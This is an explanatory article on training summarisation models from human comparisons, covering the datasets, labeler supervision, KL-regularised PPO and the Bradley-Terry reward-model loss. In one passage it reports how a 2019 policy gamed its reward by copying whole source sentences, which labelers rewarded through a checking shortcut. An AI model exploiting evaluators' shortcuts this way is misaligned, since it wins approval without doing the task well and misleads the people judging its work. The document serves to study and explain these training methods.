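# Training summarisation models from human comparisons: reward models and the KL-regularised policy update

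## Why imitation is not enough, and the method in outline

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to produce a short text that conveys the main content of a longer one. Most current systems use a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually turn this network into a summariser by training it further on texts paired with human-written summaries.

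Training from human comparisons adds a different kind of evidence, people's judgements of which of two summaries of the same text is better. A second network, the reward model, learns from those judgements to score any summary. The language model then learns to write summaries that score well, under a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI developed this method for summaries in 2019 and 2020, and in 2022 they extended it to many kinds of instructions with InstructGPT. The general technique is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

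### Imitation by maximum likelihood

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, and multiplying the probabilities of each token in a text gives the probability of the whole text. If the beginning is fixed (say, a Reddit post followed by "TL;DR:"), the model defines a probability distribution over everything that could follow, and so over summaries of that post.

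In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. The language model is a policy because it assigns probabilities to the next token, which is the action, given the post and the summary so far, which are the situation. We write π(y|x) for the probability that the model assigns to a summary y of a text x.

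Probabilities of whole texts are minute. A 40-token summary in which every token had a probability of one half would itself have a probability below one in a trillion. Practitioners therefore use the log probability, which turns the product into a sum over tokens:

log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning by maximum likelihood adjusts the network to maximise the average of this sum over a dataset of human-written summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with models pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them in a single pass through the summaries. The result is the supervised model, π_SFT.

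The sum of log probabilities does not separate an invented fact from a choice among synonyms. Suppose a human summary contains the words "my sister lent me her car". The model gives "sister" a probability of 70% and "brother" 30%, and later gives "car" 70% and "vehicle" 30%. "Sister" and "car" each add log 0.7, or about −0.36, to the sum, although "brother" would make the summary false and "vehicle" would do no harm. Stiennon and colleagues name this as one cause of the gap between the training objective and what people want from a summary.

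The objective also rewards the model for assigning probability to every human summary in the dataset, including careless ones. OpenAI describes a subtler version of this problem in its public account of the project, where it says that a model that has learned to predict what a person would say may make up facts when it is unsure.

A further fault appears only when the model writes on its own. It was trained to continue human text but must now continue its own output, so one slip creates a context unlike anything in the training data and makes more slips likely. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) describe the result in the small recurrent networks of that time, which produced text with correct spelling and punctuation that jumped from topic to topic, and melodies that wandered or got stuck on one note. Searching for high-probability outputs instead of sampling at random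 often helps, but it can also cause repetition. Stiennon and colleagues expected compounding errors to matter most in long outputs, so this is probably the least serious of the faults for a summary of under 48 tokens.

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 by maximum likelihood and checked 30 of its summaries on each of two datasets. They found statements that the source did not support in 22 of the 30 Reddit summaries and 11 of the 30 news summaries. The model often swapped names or ran separate sentences together. The samples were small and the researchers judged the summaries themselves, but chance is unlikely to explain a failure rate of nearly three in four on Reddit posts.

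Using a bigger network did not clearly solve the problem either. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries from their supervised models and measured how often people preferred the one with the higher log probability. People preferred it between 54% and 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The log probabilities of a 6.7-billion-parameter model did not predict preferences reliably better than those of a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

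### ROUGE as a stand-in for quality

If likelihood is the wrong target, an automatic measure of quality might serve instead. The standard one is ROUGE, which counts how many of the words or word sequences in a reference summary (the human-written summary that comes with the text) also appear in the generated one. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both summaries contain in the same order.

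Word overlap is a crude proxy for meaning. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes an article in which the boxer Pacquiao promises to be punctual after his opponent turned up late. The machine summary included the sentence "Mayweather has promised to be on time for the fight", which names the wrong boxer but would match nine words out of ten in a correct reference that differed only in the name.

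The same researchers measured the problem on 500 news articles, each with five summaries rated by crowd workers. ROUGE ranks whole systems well, because averaging over many articles cancels the noise, but it ranks summaries of a single article poorly. Its rank correlation with the human ratings within an article was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the variant, and only about four in ten of the summaries that were good by ROUGE were also good by the ratings. Training requires ranking summaries of the same article, since the model improves by learning which of its possible summaries of one text is better.

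Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched the preferences of their labelers (the people they paid to compare summaries) about 57% of the time on pairs from the supervised models. This is better than it looks, because labelers agreed with one another only about 70% of the time on such pairs. But on pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, which wrote the best summaries, ROUGE did no better than chance, matching labelers' preferences about 50% of the time, while labelers still agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

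Böhm and colleagues trained one summariser twice, once to maximise ROUGE-L and once to maximise a reward learned from human ratings. The ROUGE-trained version got a higher ROUGE-1 score (40.9 against 39.2) but a lower human rating (1.75 against 2.20 on a three-point scale). Only three people rated 20 articles, so the size of the gap in human ratings is uncertain. Stiennon and colleagues found a result in the same direction when they drew many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than selecting by their reward models.

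### Two datasets: Reddit posts and news

Reddit users often end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary in a sentence or two. The TL;DR dataset collects about three million such posts. Stiennon and colleagues removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens. They also kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, because a longer summary can cover more of the post and length would otherwise be mistaken for quality. They had also noticed that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. This left 123,169 posts, and they held back about 5% for validation.

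About two thirds of these posts concern relationships, and a single forum, r/relationships, supplies 54% of the training set. A model could in principle become good at summarising posts about relationships and little else, which is one reason to test it on different material.

The CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs news articles with the bullet-point "highlights" from the two news sites. It was the more common choice for summarisation research, but news stories put the main facts first, so copying the opening three sentences (a baseline known as lead-3) already produces a strong summary. Labelers gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 on a seven-point scale and the human highlights 5.54. Part of the gap came from length, as the three sentences were about 50% longer. After adjusting statistically for length, lead-3 still scored slightly higher, at 5.68.

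Stiennon and colleagues suspected a labeling error and read 143 of the comparisons themselves. In 20 of them, lead-3 had beaten the reference highlights by three points or more, and the researchers found the labelers' reasons sound. Thirteen of those 20 highlights left out a key point, often because the editor had written for someone who had already seen the headline, which the dataset omits. Ten contained information absent from the article. A model that imitates such references is trained to state things its source does not support. The researchers therefore trained on Reddit posts, where simple copying did poorly with their labelers, and used the news articles to test whether the skill transferred.

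### Logits and KL divergence

The method rests on two quantities that recur at every later stage. A logit is a probability on the scale of log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It can be any number, positive or negative, and the logistic function turns it back into a probability:

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The difference between two summaries' reward scores is the logit of the probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 1 to 0.73 and a logit of 3 to 0.95. If one summary scores 0.5 higher than another, the odds that a labeler prefers it are e⁰·⁵ to 1, or about 1.6 to 1.

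KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions p and q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i))

The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the average, over samples from p, of the log of p's probability divided by q's. If a model used to choose between two words with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and now chooses with (0.8, 0.2), the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. It also depends on their order, so moving from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.22 nats. The contributions from each token add up over a summary, so a shift of 0.19 nats at each of 40 tokens comes to nearly 8 nats.

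### Three steps, with one post as an example

Stiennon and colleagues print a short post from a dating-advice forum. A 20-year-old man has his first ever date the next day, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. He met the woman at a festival, and they will cycle half an hour to the beach. He is nervous and excited, and he wants to know what to bring and do. In his own TL;DR, he calls it a "First date after 3 years in a relationship" and says he is terrified. The supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters produced a summary in which he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring.

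The work begins with comparisons. A labeler might see the post with these two summaries: the man's own, which blurs the fact that he has never been on a date, and the model's, which leaves it out. The labeler chooses the one that would better convey the post to someone who reads only the summary. Each record contains the post, the two summaries and the choice, and the researchers released 64,832 such records. They drew the summaries from several sources, including the supervised model, the references and the latest policy. Labelers compare summaries instead of scoring them because consistent scores are hard to get. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to make fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number.

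Next, the researchers fit a reward model to the choices. It starts as a copy of the supervised model, with a new final layer that gives a single score to a post and summary together. Training raises the score of the preferred summary relative to the other, treating the difference between the two scores as the logit of the labeler's choice. The researchers then shift the scale so that reference summaries average zero. The reward model can score summaries that no labeler has read, such as a third summary of the beach post that does mention the first date. It approximates human judgment faster and at lower cost, so a computer can run it a million times.

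Optimisation comes last. The policy starts as another copy of the supervised model, writes a summary of a post, and receives the reward model's score once the summary is complete. An algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changes the policy in small steps so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The quantity it maximises is not the bare score r but

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)]

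The second term, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is β times the KL divergence from the supervised model. It discourages the policy from producing text on which the reward model's scores mean little. The policy update doesn't use the reference summaries, so the researchers could train on 287,790 posts, including those whose TL;DR had failed the length filter. For the beach post, the trained policy produced a summary that mentioned the first ever date, the cycling and the nerves, but it ended with "Thanks!", which conveys no information. The researchers could then collect comparisons of the new policy's summaries and repeat the process.

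### Where the parts came from

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) supplied the central idea, working with Atari games and simulated robotics. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, a network learned a reward from their choices, and the program trained on that reward. The aim was to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula.

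The KL penalty has a separate origin. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues wanted a network to compose melodies that obeyed rules of music theory without losing what it had learned from real tunes, so they kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised divergence from it. They divided the reward by a constant instead of multiplying the penalty by that constant, which gives the same trade-off. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to chatbots, with rewards based on signs such as the sentiment of a user's replies and the length of the conversation.

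In 2019, two groups applied learned rewards to summarisation. Böhm and colleagues used 2,500 rated news summaries, and found that a reward model trained to predict which of two summaries was rated higher did slightly better than one trained to predict the ratings themselves. Ziegler and colleagues combined comparisons, a large pretrained language model and the KL penalty, and collected 60,000 human labels for each summarisation task. Their labelers liked the results very much, but the policies had mostly become "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues, who included many members of Ziegler's team, kept the design, used larger models, and spent much of their effort on the labelers.

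## Collecting human comparisons of summaries

A reward model can only learn the standard its labelers apply, which may differ from the one the researchers intended. Ziegler and colleagues had this problem in 2019, when their labelers were very pleased with the trained policies but the researchers were not.

### A policy that learned to copy

After training on 60,000 labels per dataset, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail. By majority vote of three, labelers preferred its summaries to the reference summaries on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source, a baseline that needs no training, to the policy's summary on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

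The policy copied selectively. It opened its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with "hi", "hello" or a similar opening. The pretrained model never copied these openings, so the policy may have learned nothing from the reward model beyond copying.

One cause of the copying was the instructions, which told labelers to reject summaries containing information absent from the source but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and the pretrained model was accurate when it occasionally copied, so the labels reinforced copying. The researchers judged 26 of the policy's 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 for the supervised model.

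Labelers also ranked copied text far above human summaries, which accuracy alone doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers took a shortcut by mainly checking whether sentences appeared in the source, which is much faster than judging whether a paraphrase is fair. They inferred this from the results and did not observe it. For news articles, the preference may have been partly sound, since many of the highlights were poor. For Reddit posts, the shortcut is the more likely explanation, because the more closely supervised labelers in 2020 rated simple copying poorly on those posts.

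This policy was trained from the pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. Starting from the supervised model instead cut whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news, but the new policy invented details, and only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate. The change also did not fix the labeling problem, since labelers preferred the copying policy on 80% of posts.

The agreement rates also suggest a problem with the labels. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same one 61% of the time and two labelers 46%, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. (The paper's text gives 46% as the rate between researchers and labelers, but its breakdown gives that figure for pairs of labelers.) Labelers who shared a shortcut would produce this pattern, although the margins of error for the 46% and 38%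 figures almost overlap.

### What to ask the labelers

An early version of the project asked labelers to rate summaries from 1 to 10. Ratings can carry more information than choices, but Ziegler and colleagues found them hard to use. Two careful labelers might use the scale differently, so one person's 6 was another's 8. Ratings also drifted during training as labelers adjusted their expectations to the summaries the policy was producing. And if most scores were 7 or 8, a labeler could pass the quality checks by always entering one of those numbers. Comparisons avoid the first two problems because the same person judges both summaries at the same time.

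The number of summaries shown at once also matters. Reading the post takes much of the labeler's time, and choosing the best of four summaries gives three pairwise results from one reading, since the winner beats each of the others. Choosing between two gives only one. But the four summaries often have different faults, and the labeler has to decide which fault matters least. Honest labelers then disagree more, which makes careless ones harder to detect. Stiennon and colleagues showed two summaries at a time.

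### When to collect the labels

Offline collection, the simplest plan, gathers every label before reinforcement learning starts, using summaries from the starting model. By the end of training, the policy may write summaries unlike any that the labelers judged. Online collection sends labelers summaries from the current policy throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run and paused policy training whenever labels fell behind schedule.

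Labelers preferred the online policy to an offline one trained on the same number of labels. They did so on 65% of news articles, but for Reddit posts the paper gives 71% in its introduction and 64% in its results. Each figure is based on 1,024 texts, so sampling error is small, but the researchers did not measure how much results vary between training runs. In the same results, the policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 on 60% of Reddit posts, probably because of this variation, and the online policy's 64% is not much larger than that 60%.

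Online collection was also hard to run. A bug in any one of the labelling, reward-model or policy code stopped all three. The labelling company, Scale AI, tested its workers by mixing in items on which trusted labellers had agreed. Those items came from the original model, so they became recognisable as the policy changed. By the time the company identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's labels.

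Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting comparisons in batches. Labelers judge the newest policy's summaries only between training runs, and the reward model stays fixed during each run. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this plan and called it offline, although their later batches included summaries from trained policies.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) renewed the case for online collection. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a wide range of prompts, including summarisation, and compared offline collection, collection in batches of 25,600 choices, and an online system that updated both networks after every 64 choices. The batched and online methods both did much better than offline collection for the same number of choices. Performance in earlier online systems tended to collapse partway through training, and the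 researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each learning signal. However, a large reward model simulated all the human choices. Simulated choices involve no delays, shifting standards or shortcuts, so the experiment addresses the computing problems of 2019 but does not test the problems with labelers.

### Training and supervising the labelers

Before writing instructions, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed their disagreements. The instructions list six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers gave labelers no rule for weighing one quality against another, but told them they would learn to do this through practice and feedback.

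New labelers came from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They first did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, which removes much of the incentive to take shortcuts.

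In the main task, labelers read the summaries before they saw the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. These notes, called "naive interpretations", help because an ambiguous summary seems clear to anyone who already knows the story. Someone who has read only "First date after 3 years in a relationship", from the beach post, would probably infer a recent break-up. A labeler who has written that down is more likely to notice the mismatch when reading the post. Labelers then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

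Most comparisons went to one labeler each, but 10% to 20% of each labeler's work came from a shared pool. The researchers used this pool to measure agreement and to show labelers where they had differed from others. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. Labeling the training set took thousands of hours.

Labelers' standards could still have shifted over the months. To check, the researchers included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the reference summaries in most batches and tracked how often labelers preferred each. The rate stayed constant within noise. This check would miss a change in standards that did not affect that comparison, such as a growing tolerance for a fault that only the later policies showed.

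*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of how people read when they are supervised less closely. The researchers blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies and revealed it only under the mouse pointer, which let them record what 300 online workers read. The workers disproportionately skipped the later parts of replies and went back to the prompt in only 26% of trials. Agreement tended to be higher when workers re-read and lower when they spent a long time reading, perhaps because the hard cases took longer. The study paid workers a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, which rewards speed. Skimming would do more damage in summarisation, because a labeler can check a summary's accuracy only against the post.

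Stiennon and colleagues also published a voluntary survey of 21 labelers, of whom 45% were American and 30% Filipino. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), citing a separate analysis, reports that developers of major models virtually stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

### How often people agreed

The 2019 and 2020 agreement rates are not directly comparable, because random guessing would produce 25% agreement with the four options used in 2019 and 50% with the two used in 2020. A rough correction is to subtract the chance rate from the observed rate, then divide by 100% minus the chance rate. For two researchers in 2019, this gives (61 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 48%.

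| Judges | 2019, best of four | Corrected for chance | 2020, better of two | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61 ± 5% | 48% | 73 ± 4% | 46% |
| Researcher and labeler | 38 ± 5% | 17% | 77 ± 2% | 54% |
| Two labelers | 46 ± 2% | 28% | 72% | 44% |

Agreement between researchers and labelers rose from 17% to 54% of the range between chance and perfect agreement. Researchers agreed with one another about as well in both projects, which suggests the task had not become much easier. The 54% corresponds to 77% raw agreement, measured on pairs of summaries written by a small supervised model. Across the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73% raw agreement, or 46% after correcting for chance, which is still a large improvement. Better summaries may account for part of it, but closer supervision of the labelers is the obvious explanation.

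Agreement also depended on the pair of summaries. The best labelers matched researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons, while the weakest matched them about 65% of the time on two summaries from the same trained policy. Researchers also agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on such pairs. When they discussed the comparisons, their agreement reached about 95%, so much of the disagreement came from things one reader had missed or weighed differently.

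Taking the majority of three labels helped a little, raising agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If labelers erred independently and every pair were equally hard, the majority would have matched researchers about 81% of the time. The shortfall suggests that some pairs are hard for everyone, or that labelers share habits that researchers don't. The team usually bought one label per pair and spent the money on more pairs.

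Throwing out doubtful labels did not help either. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but they still improved it. Removing the labelers who agreed least with the others did not help. For the validation data used to choose between reward models, however, the researchers kept only labels above a confidence threshold. They set each labeler's threshold at the level where they expected the labeler to agree with them 80% of the time. Noisy labels can still add information during training, but in validation they can cause a correct prediction to be marked wrong.

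Some of the noise comes from people being inconsistent in their own judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and the task differs from summarisation, but the result suggests that not all disagreement between labelers reflects a difference of values. Consistency was low for replies that people had called only slightly better, so the researchers used only the "much better" judgements to test their models.

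### A decision by four votes to three

Stiennon and colleagues include a comparison that shows how a careful group can disagree. In the text being summarised, a woman planning her wedding has to try on dresses with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14, and she fears turning into a "blubbering baby" and causing offence. She also complains that her best friend lives too far away to help and that her sister expects to be maid of honour.

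In one summary, the poster has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. This covers both of her worries, but she never quite says that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other summary includes only her fear that she will turn into a blubbering baby and offend her mother-in-law. It is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one.

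The instructions favour the broader summary because they put essence above accuracy, but they allow either choice. With one label per pair, the dataset would record which summary the labeler preferred, but not that the vote was close or that the dispute was about coverage. The reward model has to infer the trade-off from many such choices.

Ziegler and colleagues had suggested asking labelers to describe a summary's problems or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both exist. Clearer rules can also help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially when their training data followed clear annotation protocols, although some preferences were still ill-defined. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect no prior preference, because people produce one only when the task demands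 it. This seems less of a concern for summaries than for open-ended conversation, because labelers can check a summary against the post.

### Where the 64,832 comparisons came from

The team drew summaries from whatever models it had at the time, without a systematic plan. The comparisons included reference summaries, outputs from several supervised models and four policies trained with PPO, and best-of-N samples. A best-of-N sample is the summary that an earlier reward model scored highest out of N, where N ranged from 8 to 512. The published breakdown for the final reward model has four groups, which total 64,709 comparisons, slightly fewer than the 64,832 released.

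| Contents of the pair | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A reference summary and a supervised model's summary | 21,484 | 33% |
| Two summaries from supervised models | 19,166 | 30% |
| At least one best-of-N summary, none from a PPO policy | 9,379 | 14% |
| At least one summary from a PPO policy | 14,680 | 23% |

The team collected most of the PPO comparisons late. They made up under 6% of the 47,145 comparisons used to train the previous reward model, but 69% of the 17,564 that the team then added. More than half of the PPO comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy, the kind labelers found hardest.

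The late comparisons matter because the policy moves far from the supervised model during training. Most of them came from two PPO policies, whose KL divergences from the supervised model were 9.4 and 19 nats. At 19 nats, a summary written by the policy is typically about e¹⁹, or 180 million, times as probable under the policy as under the supervised model. Comparisons of supervised summaries would therefore contain very little such text, and a reward model trained only on them would have to extrapolate. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended 18 nats from its supervised model, within the range the late comparisons covered. The team did not train a matching reward model without the late comparisons, so their separate contribution is unknown.

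### Choosing which pairs to label

The 2020 team picked at random from the summaries its chosen models produced. Later researchers have tried to choose the pairs that would improve the reward model most. Asghari and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each prompt and attached 100 small networks to the reward model to predict the labeler's choice for every possible pair. They then collected a simulated choice for the pair on which the predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 of these choices, their system matched an offline system that had used 200,000. They project a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices, but they extrapolated this figure from fitted curves.

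Other results conflict on which pairs are most useful to compare. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties because the most ambiguous pairs give the model the most information. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found pairs with a large predicted gap in quality more useful. They compared nine ways of choosing pairs from the replies of 30 language models, with another language model as judge. Their best method for training reward models picked the pair with the largest plausible gap. It raised the score on a standard reward-model test by 0.339, compared with 0.297 for the most uncertain pairs and 0.278 for random pairs. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

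Part of the conflict arises because "a close pair" can mean two things. Asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the model in Asghari and colleagues' experiment produced "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which tie because they mean the same thing, so a label for them is nearly useless. It also produced "positive" and "Neutral.", and a label for that pair is informative because the answers differ. The source of the replies also matters, since thirty models of different sizes produce many pairs that differ widely in quality, while two summaries from one trained policy seldom differ that much.

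Human error is a particular problem for near-ties, because people agree least on these pairs. A partial remedy, proposed in the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is to choose the labeler along with the pair, so that the hardest comparisons go to the most reliable people. Neither Asghari and colleagues nor Melikidze and colleagues used human labelers, so their savings may be smaller in a project like the 2020 one. The evidence for sampling from the current policy is stronger, because this method also helped when people supplied the labels.

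## Training the reward model on pairwise choices

A comparison records which of two summaries a labeler preferred, but the policy update requires a numerical score for any single summary. Researchers therefore assume a formula that turns two summaries' scores into the probability that a labeler prefers one to the other. They then search for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

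### The loss

The formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in *Biometrika* in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked with the same model in the 1920s to score tournaments.) Each item has a positive strength s, and item A beats item B with probability

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

An item three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins three times out of four. A network's output can be negative, so it is easier to work with the logarithm of the strength, r = ln s. Substituting eʳ for s and dividing top and bottom by the strength of A gives

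P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on a different scale, where a difference of 1 in r corresponds to about 174 points.

For summaries, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for a summary y of a text x. If the labelers' choices are independent of one another once the scores are known, the probability of the whole dataset is the product, over all comparisons, of σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). Maximum likelihood looks for the network weights that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. Each comparison then contributes

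loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

and Stiennon and colleagues minimised the average over their dataset. This is ordinary logistic regression on differences between rewards, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out.

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.2 to a summary of the beach post that mentions the first ever date, and 0.4 to the man's own TL;DR. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that 69% of labelers will prefer the first summary. If the labeler prefers it, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler prefers the TL;DR, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Equal scores would give a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, either way, so the gap lowers the loss by 0.32 when the labeler agrees with the model and raises it by 0.48 when the labeler disagrees.

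### How the loss moves the scores

Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss. Write d for the score of the preferred summary minus the score of the rejected one. The gradient with respect to the network's weights is

∇loss = −(1 − σ(d)) × (∇r(x, preferred) − ∇r(x, rejected))

Each update raises the preferred summary's score and lowers the other's. The factor 1 − σ(d), labelled "pull" in the table below, is the probability the model had given to the labeler preferring the other summary.

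| Gap in favour of the labeler's choice | Predicted probability of that choice | Loss | Pull on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A confident mistake, shown in the bottom row, produces a gradient about twenty times as large as a confident correct prediction does. The gradient with respect to the score difference can never exceed 1 in size, so one absurd label cannot dominate training. But a careless wrong label on an obvious pair produces the same large gradient as a confident mistake by the model, and it pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

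Now suppose many labelers judge one pair and 73% prefer A. Their choices push the gap up with a total force of 0.73 × (1 − σ(d)), and the other 27% push it down with a force of 0.27 × σ(d). The forces balance when σ(d) = 0.73, which means a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. The average loss at that point is 0.58, and no score can reduce it further, because what remains is the labelers' own disagreement. (A 73% majority is a weaker consensus than a 73% agreement rate. Two labelers drawn at random from this group would agree 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time.)

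The 2020 dataset usually contains one label per pair, so it doesn't show when a pair has a 73% majority. The network has to be trained to estimate that majority from choices about similar summaries. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a project that ranks language models by human votes. Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or over 26,000 for each model, which is plenty to estimate a separate strength for each one. A typical reward-model dataset has half as many comparisons as responses, because each response appears only once, and this is far too few to estimate a separate score for each response.

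The reward model avoids this problem because it computes the score from features of the text, so a choice about one summary also changes the scores of others like it. Statisticians had used the same method since the 1970s to predict results for sports teams that had not yet played. Sun and colleagues prove that a network fitted this way recovers the true gaps between scores as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that true scores exist and vary smoothly with the features, that training gets close to the best possible fit, and that few pairs are very lopsided. It gives no practical estimate of how close the fitted gaps will be to the true ones with 64,832 comparisons.

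### What comparisons leave undetermined

Add 5 to the score of every summary of the beach post and leave all other posts alone. Every gap between two summaries of that post stays the same, so every predicted probability and every loss stays the same too. In general, for any function f of the text alone,

[r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Comparisons between summaries of the same post cannot determine f, however many there are. The f that the network learns depends on its starting weights and on the features that posts share.

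This freedom does not affect the reward model's main purpose, because adding f(x) changes the reward of every summary of a post by the same amount. The best policy stays the same, as does the highest-scoring of N summaries of that post. But adding f(x) can change comparisons across posts. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, checked their data filter by scoring the TL;DRs it had removed. These averaged more than 0.5 lower than the ones they kept, which they interpreted as odds of 1.6 to 1. Since one network scored all the TL;DRs, this is reasonable evidence that the removed ones were worse, but the loss does not justify the exact odds because each TL;DR summarises a different post.

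Researchers usually fix the overall level of the scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries average 0, which makes a positive score mean roughly "better than a typical reference". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues did the same with labeler-written responses in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The shift is a single number for the whole dataset, so it does not determine f, which can take a different value for every post.

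Ziegler and colleagues also normalised the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over summaries from the pretrained model, because they retrained the reward model many times in a run and wanted its scale to stay the same. The known scale was also useful for a formatting rule, which gave any summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75 a fixed score of −1, one standard deviation below the average.

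A drawback of rescaling is that a gap of 1 between scores no longer means odds of e to 1. Rescaling also changes what the KL coefficient β means, since β weighs the reward against the KL penalty. Halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, so the values of β in the 2019 and 2020 papers are not in the same units.

### Choices among more than two summaries

Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four. The natural extension of the Bradley-Terry formula is the softmax, which gives option b the probability

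P(b) = e^r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ e^r(x, yᵢ)

The loss is −log P(b), where b is the option the labeler chose. With two options, the softmax reduces to σ of the chosen summary's score minus the other's. Equation 1 in the paper omits the minus sign, so minimising it as printed would lower the chosen summary's score.

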